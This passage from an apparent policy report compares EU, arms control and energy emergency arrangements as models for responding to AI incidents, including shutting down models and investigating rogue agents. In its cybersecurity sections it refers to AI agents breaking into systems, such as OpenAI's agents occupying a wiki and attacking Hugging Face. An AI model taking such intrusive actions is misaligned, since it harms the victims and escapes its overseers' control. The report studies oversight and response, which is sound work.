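The EU's budget for the Mechanism rose from about €1 billion in 2014–2020 to €3.7 billion in 2021–2027, of which €2.9 billion was for rescEU. By the end of 2024, only 31 percent of rescEU projects were even partly operational. A contract for two transport planes ran 27 months late. In the worst case, the EU's anti-fraud office recommended recovering €91 million of the €114 million meant for generators in one country, after finding inflated prices and unfair advantages for some contractors. The generators left in that country's warehouses are unavailable because of criminal or other national investigations.

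Much of the money came from a temporary COVID-19 recovery fund that officials had to spend quickly. When applicants asked for less than the Commission had available for chemical, biological and nuclear emergencies, it suggested they ask for more, and one raised its budget by 113 percent. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a real reason to buy more equipment, but the spending deadline also influenced these decisions. The Commission also did not know what equipment some countries already had, because they kept this secret on national security grounds. Governments would probably be at least as secretive about their AI experts and chips.

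When the Commission invited bids for the recovery-fund projects, it did not plan for maintaining the stockpiles after the projects were due to end in September 2026. Only one of the projects the auditors examined had prepared for this, with a contract clause that allowed another year of maintenance. One stockpile needed €10 million for basic storage, or €68 million for full upkeep, including replacing expired medicines. The Commission has allowed the projects to continue until the end of 2028, but by March 2026 it had not settled who would pay for the maintenance.

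The Commission wants €10.7 billion for 2028–2034. That sum also covers health programmes, and the comparable figure for the current period is €5.3 billion, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors sceptical about Civil Protection Mechanism*, so the budget would roughly double. The auditors criticised the proposed budget as not transparent enough.

### What the before-and-after comparison cannot prove

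It is hard to tell how much rescEU's ownership rules contributed to the improvement since 2017, because so much else changed. The Mechanism's budget more than tripled. Countries activated it 657 times between 2020 and 2024, four times as often as in the previous five years, which gave officials far more practice. Since 2022 the Commission has also stationed firefighters in southern Europe before the fire season starts. Spending an extra €2.9 billion on the voluntary pool might have worked well too.

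The evidence on speed is also limited. The auditors looked at nine missions, all after the reserve was created, and did not measure how quickly similar help arrived before 2019.

The generators allow a better comparison because officials tried both methods in the same emergency. The pool had no generators, and the Commission judged that voluntary offers fell far short of the need, so it used the reserve. But some governments may have offered less because they knew rescEU had generators.

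A reserve could also tempt countries to neglect their own defences. To guard against this, the 2019 law normally requires the Commission to follow up on a country's prevention and preparedness if the country asks for the same kind of help with the same kind of disaster three times in three years.

A reserve probably helps most when many countries need the same scarce resource at once. In early 2020, nobody had masks to spare, so better coordination of offers would have achieved little.

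### Cybersecurity firms on call

The European Union's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025) created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, which buys private security firms' time in advance. The firms help victims of serious cyberattacks investigate, limit the damage and begin to recover. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the Reserve for the Commission. ENISA had already managed a smaller scheme of this kind, the Cybersecurity Support Action, according to its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026).

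By June 2026 the Reserve had contracts with 47 providers, according to *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks* (Poireault, 2026). Each firm must show that its staff are competent and independent, protect confidential evidence, and hold security clearance where a member state requires it. It also needs experience of similar work for public authorities or critical industries. The Reserve can hire an EU-based firm under foreign control only if European-controlled firms may lack the necessary expertise or capacity, and if the security risk is proportionate.

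The European Commission is providing €36 million for the Reserve, according to its *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025). Security Careers Help, a specialist website, reports that this covers three years and is in addition to ENISA's annual budget of €26.9 million. That gives the Reserve about €12 million a year for the whole EU. The full €36 million would pay for roughly 12 weeks of OpenAI's search for past breaches.

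#### Who can ask, and how soon they get an answer

A company has to go through its national cyber authority to get help from the Reserve. The authority must make the request, describe the attack and its likely effects, and show that the country is already doing what it can. The help must go to an organisation in a critical sector, such as a hospital or an electricity company. EU institutions apply through their joint cybersecurity service.

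ENISA must answer these requests within 48 hours. If several arrive together, it prioritises them by factors such as the severity of the attack and the risk that it will spread to other countries. The deadline covers only the answer; the firms must be able to start work "within a short timeframe", which the Act does not define.

Two days for a decision would be fast enough in the earlier example of an AI incident that becomes irreversible after ten days. Detection and escalation take three days, so the firms would have five days left to get to work. A two-day decision would have been too slow at Hugging Face, where the break-in spread within hours.

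Countries outside the EU face a longer procedure, most of which they have to complete before an attack:

1. The country joins the relevant part of the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund, under an agreement that covers the Reserve.
2. It tells the Commission how well prepared it is for cyberattacks.
3. The Commission checks its preparations and whether support would fit the EU's foreign policy.
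4. The Council of the EU, where member governments vote, authorises support for up to a year. It should normally decide within eight weeks of the Commission's proposal.
5. In an attack, the Commission assesses the country's request "without undue delay" but with no fixed deadline.

The Council approved access for Ukraine in June 2026, and Moldova already had it, according to the European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026). Under this procedure, the political argument about whether to help a country takes place before an emergency. But the authorisation lasts only a year and the Council can cancel it at any time, so a country could lose access shortly before needing it.

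#### What happens to unused hours

Any standby force costs money while it waits, as Sweden found with its unused Battlegroup. The Reserve reduces this waste by letting users convert unused response time into related services, such as training and exercises. Each firm must set out the conversion terms in its bid. The EU can also carry unspent money over to the following year.

An AI reserve should copy this rule. Engineers who are not dealing with an emergency could test a hospital's defences against AI agents, or practise shutting down a model with its developer. But if users convert too many hours early in the year, few will be left for a crisis in December, so the managers would have to hold some hours back until the contract period was nearly over.

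### Has anyone used the Reserve?

There is no public record of the Reserve being activated for a real incident. ENISA tested the request procedure in Cyber Europe 2026, an exercise in which fictional attackers halted port traffic and stopped trains at borders. It was the first exercise in the series to include the Reserve, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*. The lack of activations does not yet count as a failure, because the Reserve's managers expected it to become fully operational only at the end of 2025 (GIT Sicherheit, 2025). The Commission must publish an evaluation by 5 February 2027.

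The Reserve also appears to have played no part in the AI break-ins of 2026. OpenAI named no government body among those that helped it respond. Australia has no access to the Reserve, so it could not have asked for help with the Medicare portal. The dormant German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents occupied probably would not have counted as critical. Hugging Face might have qualified if a member state had treated it as a cloud provider, but it had already hired its own forensic specialists.

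### What the Reserve would lack in an AI emergency

The Reserve's firms work for the victim, so they can do only about half of the job in an AI incident.

| Task | Can the Reserve do it? |
|---|---|
| Examine the victim's servers and help restore them | Yes, if the victim is in a critical sector and its national authority asks |
| Read the developer's logs of what the AI agents did | Only if the developer agrees |
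| Test the model that caused the harm | Only if the developer agrees, or if anyone can download the model |
| Order the developer to shut the system down | No |

A firm gets its access from an agreement with the authority that asked for help, and sometimes with the victim, but not with the AI developer. In the Hugging Face case, the firms could have studied the stolen credentials and the attackers' commands, but OpenAI held the records that identified its agents as the attackers.

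ENISA can also review a major cyber incident afterwards, with the approval of the member states concerned. Its review would be more independent than METR's, which took place on OpenAI's terms. But the Act only requires ENISA to cooperate with the companies involved and gives it no power to demand their logs.

The EU's AI Act already gives the Commission some of the missing powers, letting it demand access to a model and order its withdrawal from the European market. The two laws assign these powers and the responders to different bodies. The Commission could link them by choosing several of the Reserve's firms now as the outside experts it may appoint under the AI Act. If an AI agent attacked a European hospital, one team could then examine the hospital's servers for ENISA and the model for the Commission. The Commission's powers would still not cover a model that its developer had never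 put on the European market.

Developers could also grant access by contract. A standing agreement might name the engineers who may see a model's logs in an emergency and promise them a version whose safety filters allow them to analyze attack data. At Hugging Face, the filters blocked such analysis. The agreement should also settle who pays if the engineers damage something. The Reserve's contracts have to cover liability, and under the Act, the Commission, ENISA and the authorities that request help bear no contractual liability for damage to third parties.

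Hiring suitable people would be harder for AI emergencies than for ordinary cyberattacks. Few firms have investigated a rogue AI agent, so a rule requiring past experience would exclude nearly everyone. Many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them, which makes their independence hard to guarantee. Most of those companies are American or Chinese, so a European AI reserve would probably need the exception for foreign-controlled firms far more often than the Cybersecurity Reserve does.

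## Authority granted in advance: chemical weapons inspections and the Iran sanctions snapback

The firms in the EU's Cybersecurity Reserve can read an AI developer's logs only if the developer agrees. Some arms control agreements avoid this problem by obtaining consent years before a dispute. The 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, have agreed to let inspectors into any site that another member suspects. No country is known to have requested such an inspection. Under a 2015 UN Security Council resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, one government could bring back UN sanctions even if Russia and China objected. Britain, France and Germany did so in 2025, but Russia and China deny that the sanctions are in force.

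### An inspection that any member can demand

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects sites that governments have declared. A challenge inspection lets it look anywhere else under a member's control. The treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* sets out this procedure:

1. One member sends a request to the OPCW's director-general and to its Executive Council at the same time. The request explains the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion.
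2. The director-general checks that the request is complete and prepares a team.
3. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border.
4. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. This takes three-quarters of all its members, who must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The accuser and the accused cannot vote.
5. If the Council does not stop it, the inspection goes ahead.

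The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. Abstaining has the same effect as voting to allow the inspection, which goes ahead if 11 members don't vote. MIRI's draft AI treaty adapted its inspection clause from this Convention but lets either founding power block a search.

The accused state can still slow the inspectors down. More detailed rules, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, allow it to propose a wider boundary than the one in the request and to negotiate over the difference at the site for up to 72 hours. If the two sides still disagree, the accused state's boundary stands, but it must also give access to the area in the original request. The deadlines in the table come from a timeline in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006) of the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry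 and Security.

| Step | Fastest case, in hours after inspectors arrive in the country | Slowest case |
|---|---|---|
| The host receives the request | 12 hours before | 12 hours before |
| The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site | 12 | 12 |
| Inspectors reach the site and begin watching its exits | 24 | 36 |
| The inspection begins | 27 | 108 |
| The inspection ends | 111 | 192 |

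In the slowest case, a host given the minimum notice would have five days between hearing of the request and letting inspectors in. It could not easily drive equipment away in that time, because inspectors can check vehicles leaving the site and take air and soil samples around its edge. But they may not search people or private cars on the way out.

#### Managed access

A state that has done nothing wrong may still have secrets at the site. The Convention deals with this through managed access, under which inspectors and the host negotiate what the inspectors may see. The host can remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit chemical tests to checking samples for substances listed in the Convention.

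Another method is to let the inspectors choose buildings at random. The host might let them inspect five of 20 similar buildings. If only one held weapons, they would have a 25 percent chance of picking it.

In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to any breach, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It cannot lawfully use managed access to hide a breach. If it does, the inspectors can only report how much access they had.

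### Why no government has asked

Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, called the challenge inspection the most significant part of the Convention. The Arms Control Association (2021), a Washington research group, was still urging the Convention's members to "establish a precedent" for it. There is no public record of a request for a challenge inspection since then.

Governments had occasions to request an inspection. In the Convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never asked for an inspection. Iran denied the accusations.

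One reason governments hold back is that a request exposes intelligence. The accuser has to give the Council its grounds for suspicion and specify the site, to the nearest second of latitude and longitude if possible. The accused government may be able to work out from this which satellite or informant supplied the information.

The inspectors may also find nothing. Suppose a government is 80 percent sure that a site hides chemical weapons, and that inspectors would find weapons hidden there only half the time because the host has had days to prepare. The inspectors would find nothing 60 percent of the time. The accuser should still put the chance of hidden weapons at about 67 percent, but the accused government could point to a report that found no violation. The Council would also review whether the accuser had abused its right to request an inspection, and could consider making it pay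 some of the costs.

Another risk is that an accused state can retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's own sites. The Council could reject this request as abusive only if 31 members voted to do so within 12 hours. Vindictive requests are therefore as hard to block as the serious ones this rule protects from a hostile Council.

Governments also have easier options. If one member asks another to explain something suspicious, the other must answer within ten days, and the two can arrange a visit between themselves. The director-general can also set up a special mission, as happened in Syria after reports of chemical attacks. The International Peace Institute (2017) points out that this mission had no mandate to say who was responsible. In June 2018 OPCW members voted to let the organisation identify the attackers.

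These other routes help explain why nobody requested a challenge inspection in Syria, where attacks had left victims to examine. In April 2018 the United States and its allies fired missiles at Syrian chemical weapons sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) reports that Paul Walker of Green Cross International, an environmental organisation, asked why the United States had not sent inspectors first if it knew enough about the sites to bomb them. One possible answer is that the allies wanted to destroy the sites and punish Syria, while inspectors can only establish facts. But the US Defense Department admitted that Syria had probably kept some ability to attack again, and an inspection might have shown what remained.

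The availability of easier routes explains much less in Iran's case, because there was no recent attack for a special mission to investigate. The risks to the accuser are a more likely reason, although the United States did not have to publish its reasons and other considerations may have mattered more.

The way the Convention assigns the power makes those risks worse. According to FDD (2021), a Washington think tank, only a member state, not the OPCW itself, can request access to a suspect site that a government has not declared. Other states cannot easily block the request, but the state that makes it takes the blame alone if it goes wrong.

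#### Could an unused inspection still deter?

Defenders of the Convention can reply that the threat of an inspection is enough to deter cheating. A government planning a secret weapons plant has to consider that any of 192 other governments could send inspectors there at short notice. The Convention's designers also expected challenge inspections to make routine ones more effective, since cheating would be risky at both declared and hidden plants. Unlike an EU Battlegroup, the right to demand an inspection costs little to keep, because the OPCW draws the team from inspectors it already employs.

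The threat of inspection may have deterred some governments from building chemical weapons plants, though we cannot observe plants that were never built. But the threat failed in Syria, which joined the Convention in 2013. OPCW investigators later held its forces responsible for several chemical attacks after that date. Each year without a request also gives governments more reason to think none will come. A few inspections based on modest suspicions, including some of friendly countries, would make the threat more believable and finding nothing less embarrassing.

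### How the Iran resolution reversed the veto

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the EU. The Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously in Resolution 2231, which ended the UN sanctions in six earlier resolutions. If Iran broke the deal, the Council would normally have needed a new resolution to restore the sanctions, and Russia or China could have vetoed it.

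The resolution therefore contained a "snapback", which worked as follows:

1. A participant in the deal notified the Council that it believed Iran was guilty of "significant non-performance".
2. The Council then had to vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
3. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

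Some diplomats called the snapback "reversing the power of the veto", according to Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme brings attention*. A single veto can normally block sanctions, but under the snapback, vetoing a resolution to keep sanctions lifted would bring them back. Sievers and Daws note that sanctions would also return if the resolution failed to get nine votes, so the ten elected members mattered too.

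The snapback's trigger was only a government's stated belief, which nobody had to confirm. The World Bank's pandemic insurance, by contrast, paid only after an outside firm had checked the figures. The lack of outside confirmation made the snapback quick to start and easy to dispute.

The first dispute over the snapback was about who could use it. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and tried to trigger the snapback in August 2020, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant even though it had left the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, and its president refused to start the process. A month later, the United States announced that the sanctions were back, but hardly any other government acted as if they were. An automatic trigger has no effect if those who must carry out the consequences don't accept that it was validly used.

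### The thirty days in 2025

Britain, France and Germany were still in the deal. They had started its internal dispute procedure on 14 January 2020, but then extended the time limit without setting an end date. The resolution was due to end on 18 October 2025, and nobody could use the snapback after that.

The three governments notified the Council on 28 August. They offered to extend the resolution if Iran cooperated again with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations.

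| Date in 2025 | Event | Votes for, against and abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | Britain, France and Germany notify the Council | |
| 9 September | Iran and the IAEA sign an agreement in Cairo on resuming cooperation | |
| 19 September | The Council votes on keeping the sanctions lifted | 4–9–2 |
| 26 September | The Council votes on a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the resolution by six months | 4–9–2 |
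| 27 September | The sanctions return at 8 pm in New York, which is midnight in Greenwich | |

Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour both times. Guyana and South Korea abstained. South Korea had put forward the first text because the resolution required it to do so as president of the Council (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). Russia would hold the presidency in October, so a later notice might have led to a dispute over whether the president would allow a vote.

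The draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted fell five votes short on 19 September, so no country needed to veto it. The reversed rule still decided the outcome, because if the nine opponents had instead needed to pass a resolution restoring the sanctions, Russia or China could have vetoed it, even though nine votes were exactly enough.

The threat of sanctions also gave the Europeans some leverage. Iran signed the Cairo agreement 12 days after their notice. Russia called the agreement serious progress, but France replied that Iran had not resumed cooperation or disclosed where it kept 450 kilograms of enriched uranium, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Iran renounced the agreement in November, after the sanctions had returned and the Europeans could no longer threaten to restore them.

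Three differences probably help explain why governments used the snapback but never the challenge inspection. The snapback had an expiry date, so governments would lose it if they waited too long. Three governments triggered it together and shared the blame. They could also rely on public IAEA reports that Iran had exceeded the deal's limits, so they did not have to reveal their own intelligence.

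### Sanctions that Russia and China do not recognise

Russia's representative told the Council on 26 September 2025, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Russia and China make two main arguments. The first is that the Western governments broke the deal themselves and so lost the right to complain. Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that the Europeans failed to make up for the American withdrawal and imposed unlawful sanctions of their own. The second is that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025, which took the subject off the Council's agenda.

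Britain answered that the procedure required only a participant's notice, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. On the second point, Security Council Report (2026), an independent organisation that follows the Council, explains the Western view that because the snapback came first, only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions have expired.

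The wording favours Britain, since it requires a notice from a participant but not that the participant has kept its own promises. However, Russia and China can appeal to the broader principle that nobody should benefit from a deal while breaking it, and no court has ruled on the question.

#### A committee without a chair

The snapback also restored a committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to report on violations. Neither could start work without agreement among Council members. The committee still had no chair in March 2026, when the United States used its turn as Council president to put the subject on the agenda. The meeting took place two weeks after the United States went to war with Iran, according to Reuters' *US and allies clash with Russia and China over Iran nuclear programme* (2026). Russia and China objected to holding it but could not block it, because vetoes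 do not apply to procedural questions, and they lost the vote by 11 to two, with two abstentions. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* shows no progress on choosing a chair.

The panel was no more successful. Nichols (2026) reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the whole Council had to approve its members. UN officials proposed eight people in April 2026, and diplomats said that China and Russia rejected them all, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026).

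On 17 September the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for another year. Eleven members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed it. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* noted that the mandate was due to end nine days later, and the restored panel had never had a member.

#### How well the sanctions work

There is no impartial account of who is obeying the sanctions, because the mandate of the UN panel that would have written it was vetoed. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate*, Britain insists that the sanctions bind every UN member but concedes that the Council's work will be harder. The EU restored its matching sanctions within two days of the snapback.

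VOA, which the US government funds, reports that the government accuses Russia of giving Iran attack helicopters in January 2026 and of repeatedly acquiring Iranian ballistic missiles. Only the helicopter transfer clearly happened after the snapback. The US has an obvious interest in making these accusations, and the panel that would naturally have checked them is not there to do so. But a breach would not be surprising, because Russia has said it does not consider itself bound by the snapback.

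The sanctions have not achieved their purpose in Iran either. Inspectors have been unable to verify the country's enriched uranium since the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. Their last figure was 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, according to The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions*. On 10 September 2026 the IAEA's board asked its head to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years. Two wars make it impossible to say how Iran would have responded to sanctions alone.

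The sanctions' supporters are now looking for a way to bypass the Council. A Russian veto in March 2024 ended 14 years of expert monitoring of North Korea, and the United States and its allies then set up their own monitoring team. Massoud (2026) reported on 1 October, in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, that the United States wanted a similar team for Iran. Such a team could publish useful evidence, but Russia and China would probably dismiss it as partisan.

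### Deciding and securing compliance

The snapback gave the Europeans the power to make the sanctions legally binding again, but very little power to enforce compliance or prevent violations. Its drafters reversed the veto so that it could not block the return of the sanctions, but they left the usual rules in place for almost everything that had to happen next.

| Step | Rule | Could Russia or China block it? | Result by October 2026 |
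|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the sanctions | Automatic after 30 days unless the Council votes to keep them lifted | No | Restored, though Russia and China deny it |
| Choose the committee's chair | Agreement of all Council members | Yes | No chair |
| Appoint the experts | Agreement of all Council members | Yes | None appointed |
| Renew the panel | Nine votes and no veto | Yes | Vetoed |
| Apply the sanctions | Each government acts on its own territory | Yes, on its own territory | Uneven, with no independent record |

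Better drafting could have fixed the problems in the middle three rows. The resolution could have named a chair and a list of experts in advance and kept the panel working until the Council voted to end it. The sanctions would then have had an independent monitor from the first day. The problem in the last row would have remained under any wording, because Russian officials would still have decided what Russian companies sold to Iran.

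Challenge inspections have the same limit. Every member has promised to let inspectors in, but the OPCW could not force its way in if a government refused. Its members could recommend measures against that government, refer the case to the UN and suspend some of the government's rights in the organisation, as they did with Syria in April 2021. No member has yet requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how governments would respond to one.

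An AI pause could run into the same trouble. A treaty with 20 members might let any one of them call a halt to large training runs, which would take effect after 48 hours unless 11 members voted against it. If a member called a pause and only six voted against it, the pause would become binding. But one of those six could be a major AI power that declares the call invalid, keeps its data centres running and refuses visas to the inspectors. The other members could stop selling it chips, but that would slow the data centres it builds next year more than the training run it has under way. Meanwhile, their own companies would have stopped work and would be pressing to restart. The vote would establish that the country was breaking the treaty, but the other members would have no way to stop its training run unless they already held keys to its chips.

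## What separates the arrangements that acted from those that did not

UN sanctions on Iran returned on schedule in 2025, but nobody could make Russia apply them. The EU had the opposite problem in 2008, when it had about 3,000 soldiers on call for DR Congo but its members did not agree to send them. The table compares what states committed in nine arrangements from the older fields.

| Arrangement | Forces | Funding | Authority | Who decides | Time to act | Used? |
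|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN standby list, Rwanda | Units that governments might lend | UN peacekeeping budget | New mandate each time | Security Council, then each government | A tenth of the troops after 69 days | No listed government agreed to go |
| EU Battlegroups | Two trained units on call | Mostly the countries sending troops | New EU decision each time | All governments, plus each sender | 15 days, as planned | Never |
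| ECOWAS standby force | Pledged national units | Mostly the countries sending troops | 1999 protocol | Two-thirds of a nine-member council | Same day in Benin, 41 days in The Gambia | In two of three crises |
| WHO emergency fund | WHO staff and hired experts | Pooled cash | Officials may spend it | WHO officials | Often 24 hours | Often |
| World Bank pandemic insurance | None | Up to US$425 million | Contracts with investors | A formula, then three donor governments | 107 days to trigger for COVID-19 | Once |
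| rescEU | Planes, generators, medical stocks | Mostly the EU | 2019 EU law | The Commission, except for borrowed planes | 3–24 hours for planes | Often |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | 47 firms under contract | €36 million | Power to help victims, not to order developers | ENISA | 48 hours to answer | No known use |
| Chemical challenge inspection | OPCW inspectors | OPCW budget | Treaty right to enter | One member, unless three-quarters of the Council objects | 39 hours to 5 days after notice | Never |
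| Iran snapback | None | None | 2015 UN resolution | One participant, unless the Council votes to keep sanctions lifted | 30 days | Once, and disputed |

The two arrangements that act often, the WHO fund and rescEU, both have resources of their own and officials who can release them. The Cybersecurity Reserve has both too, but is too new to judge. Challenge inspections also have people, money and legal authority behind them, yet no government has requested one, so those commitments are not enough by themselves.

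### What plans can and cannot do

Contact lists, exercises and agreed definitions help most before anyone has to make a decision. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's email took nine days to reach the Australian prime minister's office, and a named contact could have cut that to hours. An agreed definition of a reportable incident might have saved more time, because OpenAI waited at least 29 days before sending the email.

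Exercises can reveal such gaps cheaply. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which coordinates its members' emergency oil stocks, runs one entirely by email. The exercise tests whether officials in each capital can communicate and collect the right data, according to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*. Sending ready equipment also takes planning. The EU's generators reached Ukraine and Moldova late because those countries had not supplied all the delivery details.

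Planning also helps governments make rules after a crisis. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), examines the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and COVID-19. It concludes that governance after a crisis works best when it builds on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. It also calls on governments to decide beforehand which conditions would activate their emergency powers.

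How much time a plan saves depends on which steps are slow. In the earlier hypothetical incident, a body with only a contact list needed 27 days to act. Detection and escalation took three of those days, so even perfect warning would have left 24 days of negotiation and recruitment. In the Medicare case, detection and escalation took all 83 days, so a good reporting plan could have helped far more than a team of engineers on standby.

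Plans can also shorten the later steps, for example by having lawyers draft a mandate in advance, but nobody has to use the draft. Wilkinson and colleagues expect crises to weaken vetoes and make cooperation easier. That did not happen quickly enough in Rwanda, and in 2008 the fighting around Goma did not persuade Britain or Germany to send their Battlegroups.

Resources can stay idle even after the formal decision. ECOWAS ordered its force into Niger, but the soldiers belonged to national armies, and their governments never sent them. The World Bank's insurance money was held for 11 days after the trigger, until a steering body divided it. Whoever designs an emergency body therefore has to settle in advance every decision that could delay the resources, including who gets them first.

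### Seven possible reasons for acting

Governments might act because the harm threatens them too, because one state takes the lead, or because the country concerned agrees. They might also act because someone has already provided the money, because the voting rule makes approval easy, or because they have no easier alternative. Another possible reason, labelled "low cost" in the next table, is that the governments or officials deciding could expect few casualties, little expense and little blame. The table checks these conditions against nine episodes, and several answers are judgement calls.

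| Episode | Acted? | Shared harm | Lead state | Consent | Low cost | Secure funding | Easy voting rule | No easier alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN list, Rwanda 1994 | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Battlegroups, DR Congo 2008 | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| ECOWAS, Niger 2023 | No | Yes | Yes, but divided | From a captive president | No | No | Yes | No |
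| Challenge inspection, Iran | No | Partly | Yes | By treaty | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| ECOWAS, The Gambia 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| ECOWAS, Benin 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| WHO fund, Kasai 2025 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| rescEU, Portugal 2024 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Snapback, Iran 2025 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes |

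Low cost is the only factor that was present in all five episodes in which the arrangement acted and absent from the other four. This match is less impressive than it looks, because "cost" is broad enough to cover soldiers' lives in Niger, exposed intelligence in a challenge inspection and money in the Battlegroups. Anyone who already knows that a government refused can usually find a cost that explains why.

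Still, governments could see some of these costs in advance, such as whether the opposing army was likely to fight.

All five successes had an easy voting rule, but so did two failures, Niger and the challenge inspection. An easy rule is not strictly necessary either, since EU governments reached unanimity over the Central African Republic in 2014. It mainly stops a reluctant minority from blocking those willing to act, so it cannot help when nobody is willing.

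A lead state mattered in the military cases and much less in health and disaster relief. WHO officials can send US$500,000 to Kasai without a powerful government behind them, because donors have already paid. Troops, however, need someone to command them, supply them and accept responsibility for casualties. Britain did this in Sierra Leone in 2000, and Meyer and colleagues describe that operation as one of the experiences that led to the Battlegroups. The EU based the Battlegroups' size on such an operation but could not ensure that a country as determined as Britain would be available.

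Consent makes it easier to act if the person giving it has control on the ground, as was the case in Benin but not in Niger. The target's consent does not matter for sanctions.

Shared harm gives neighbours a reason to help, as Senegal had in The Gambia, but it can also make governments keep scarce supplies for themselves, as they did with masks in 2020.

#### What research on peacekeepers adds

Studies of peacekeeping also explain contributions by what each government gains or risks. In *Providing Peacekeepers* (2013), the political scientists Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams classify the motives as political, economic, security, institutional and normative. The obstacles they discuss include expense, resistance within the armed forces and a preference for working through another organisation. Their account fits the Battlegroups well, since France preferred to use its own army in Mali and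 Britain's army was already overstretched in 2008.

Payment can cover soldiers' wages and equipment, but it does little to persuade a government that fears casualties. The UN pays governments a standard monthly rate for each peacekeeper, which makes its missions affordable for poorer countries with large armies. It already did so in 1994, but the listed governments still did not send troops to Rwanda.

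Marina Henke's *Constructing Allied Cooperation* (2019) argues that coalitions of states for particular operations rarely form by themselves. The states that most want the operation recruit the others. They use their diplomatic ties to find out what each would accept in return for joining, then make the deals that bring in other states' troops. France did something similar when it lobbied other European governments before the Congo operation of 2003.

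Meyer and colleagues note that NATO, like the EU, has hardly used its multinational response force. A standing unit commits its members before anyone knows what the crisis will be, while a coalition forms afterwards from those who want to go. Coalition members are therefore more willing at the start, but recruiting them takes time, and no coalition forms if nobody cares enough to lead it.

### A test on emergency oil stocks

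The oil-importing countries that founded the IEA in 1974 have had more than 50 years to act on their promises to one another. None of the explanations above was drawn from their experience, which makes it a fairer test of those explanations.

Each IEA member must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports. Governments can own the oil themselves, give it to a special agency or order companies to store it. The IEA owns no oil and only coordinates its members' releases, according to AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states. In early 2026, members held more than 1.2 billion barrels in emergency stockpiles, and companies held another 600 million under government orders (IEA, 2026).

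#### The formula that members have not used

The founding treaty contains a nearly automatic rule for sharing oil. The amended text in Likumi.lv's *Agreement on an International Energy Program* sets out these steps:

1. The IEA's staff find that members as a group have lost, or will probably lose, oil supplies equal to at least 7 percent of their normal consumption.
2. A committee of members meets within 48 hours to check the figures, and reports within another 48.
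3. The Governing Board, on which every member sits, meets within a further 48 hours. It then has 48 hours to cancel or change the measures, which takes a special majority.
4. If it does not, every member must cut its oil consumption by 7 percent and share the available oil with the others. They have 15 days to start.

A loss of 12 percent raises the compulsory cut to 10 percent. If only one country loses more than 7 percent, it absorbs the first 7 percent and the others make up the rest. The full procedure takes up to 23 days, eight to confirm and 15 to carry out.

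Like the challenge inspection, the formula takes effect unless enough members vote to stop it. But the IEA's official history, written in the 1990s, says that members had never activated the sharing system. In all five collective actions since then, members agreed case by case to release stocks.

One explanation is that the threshold is badly designed. The Oil & Gas Journal editorial *IEA's Weakening System* argues that markets spread a shortage across countries. A country that loses one supplier outbids other buyers for oil from elsewhere, prices rise and people use less. A disruption can therefore do great damage without any country measuring a 7 percent shortfall.

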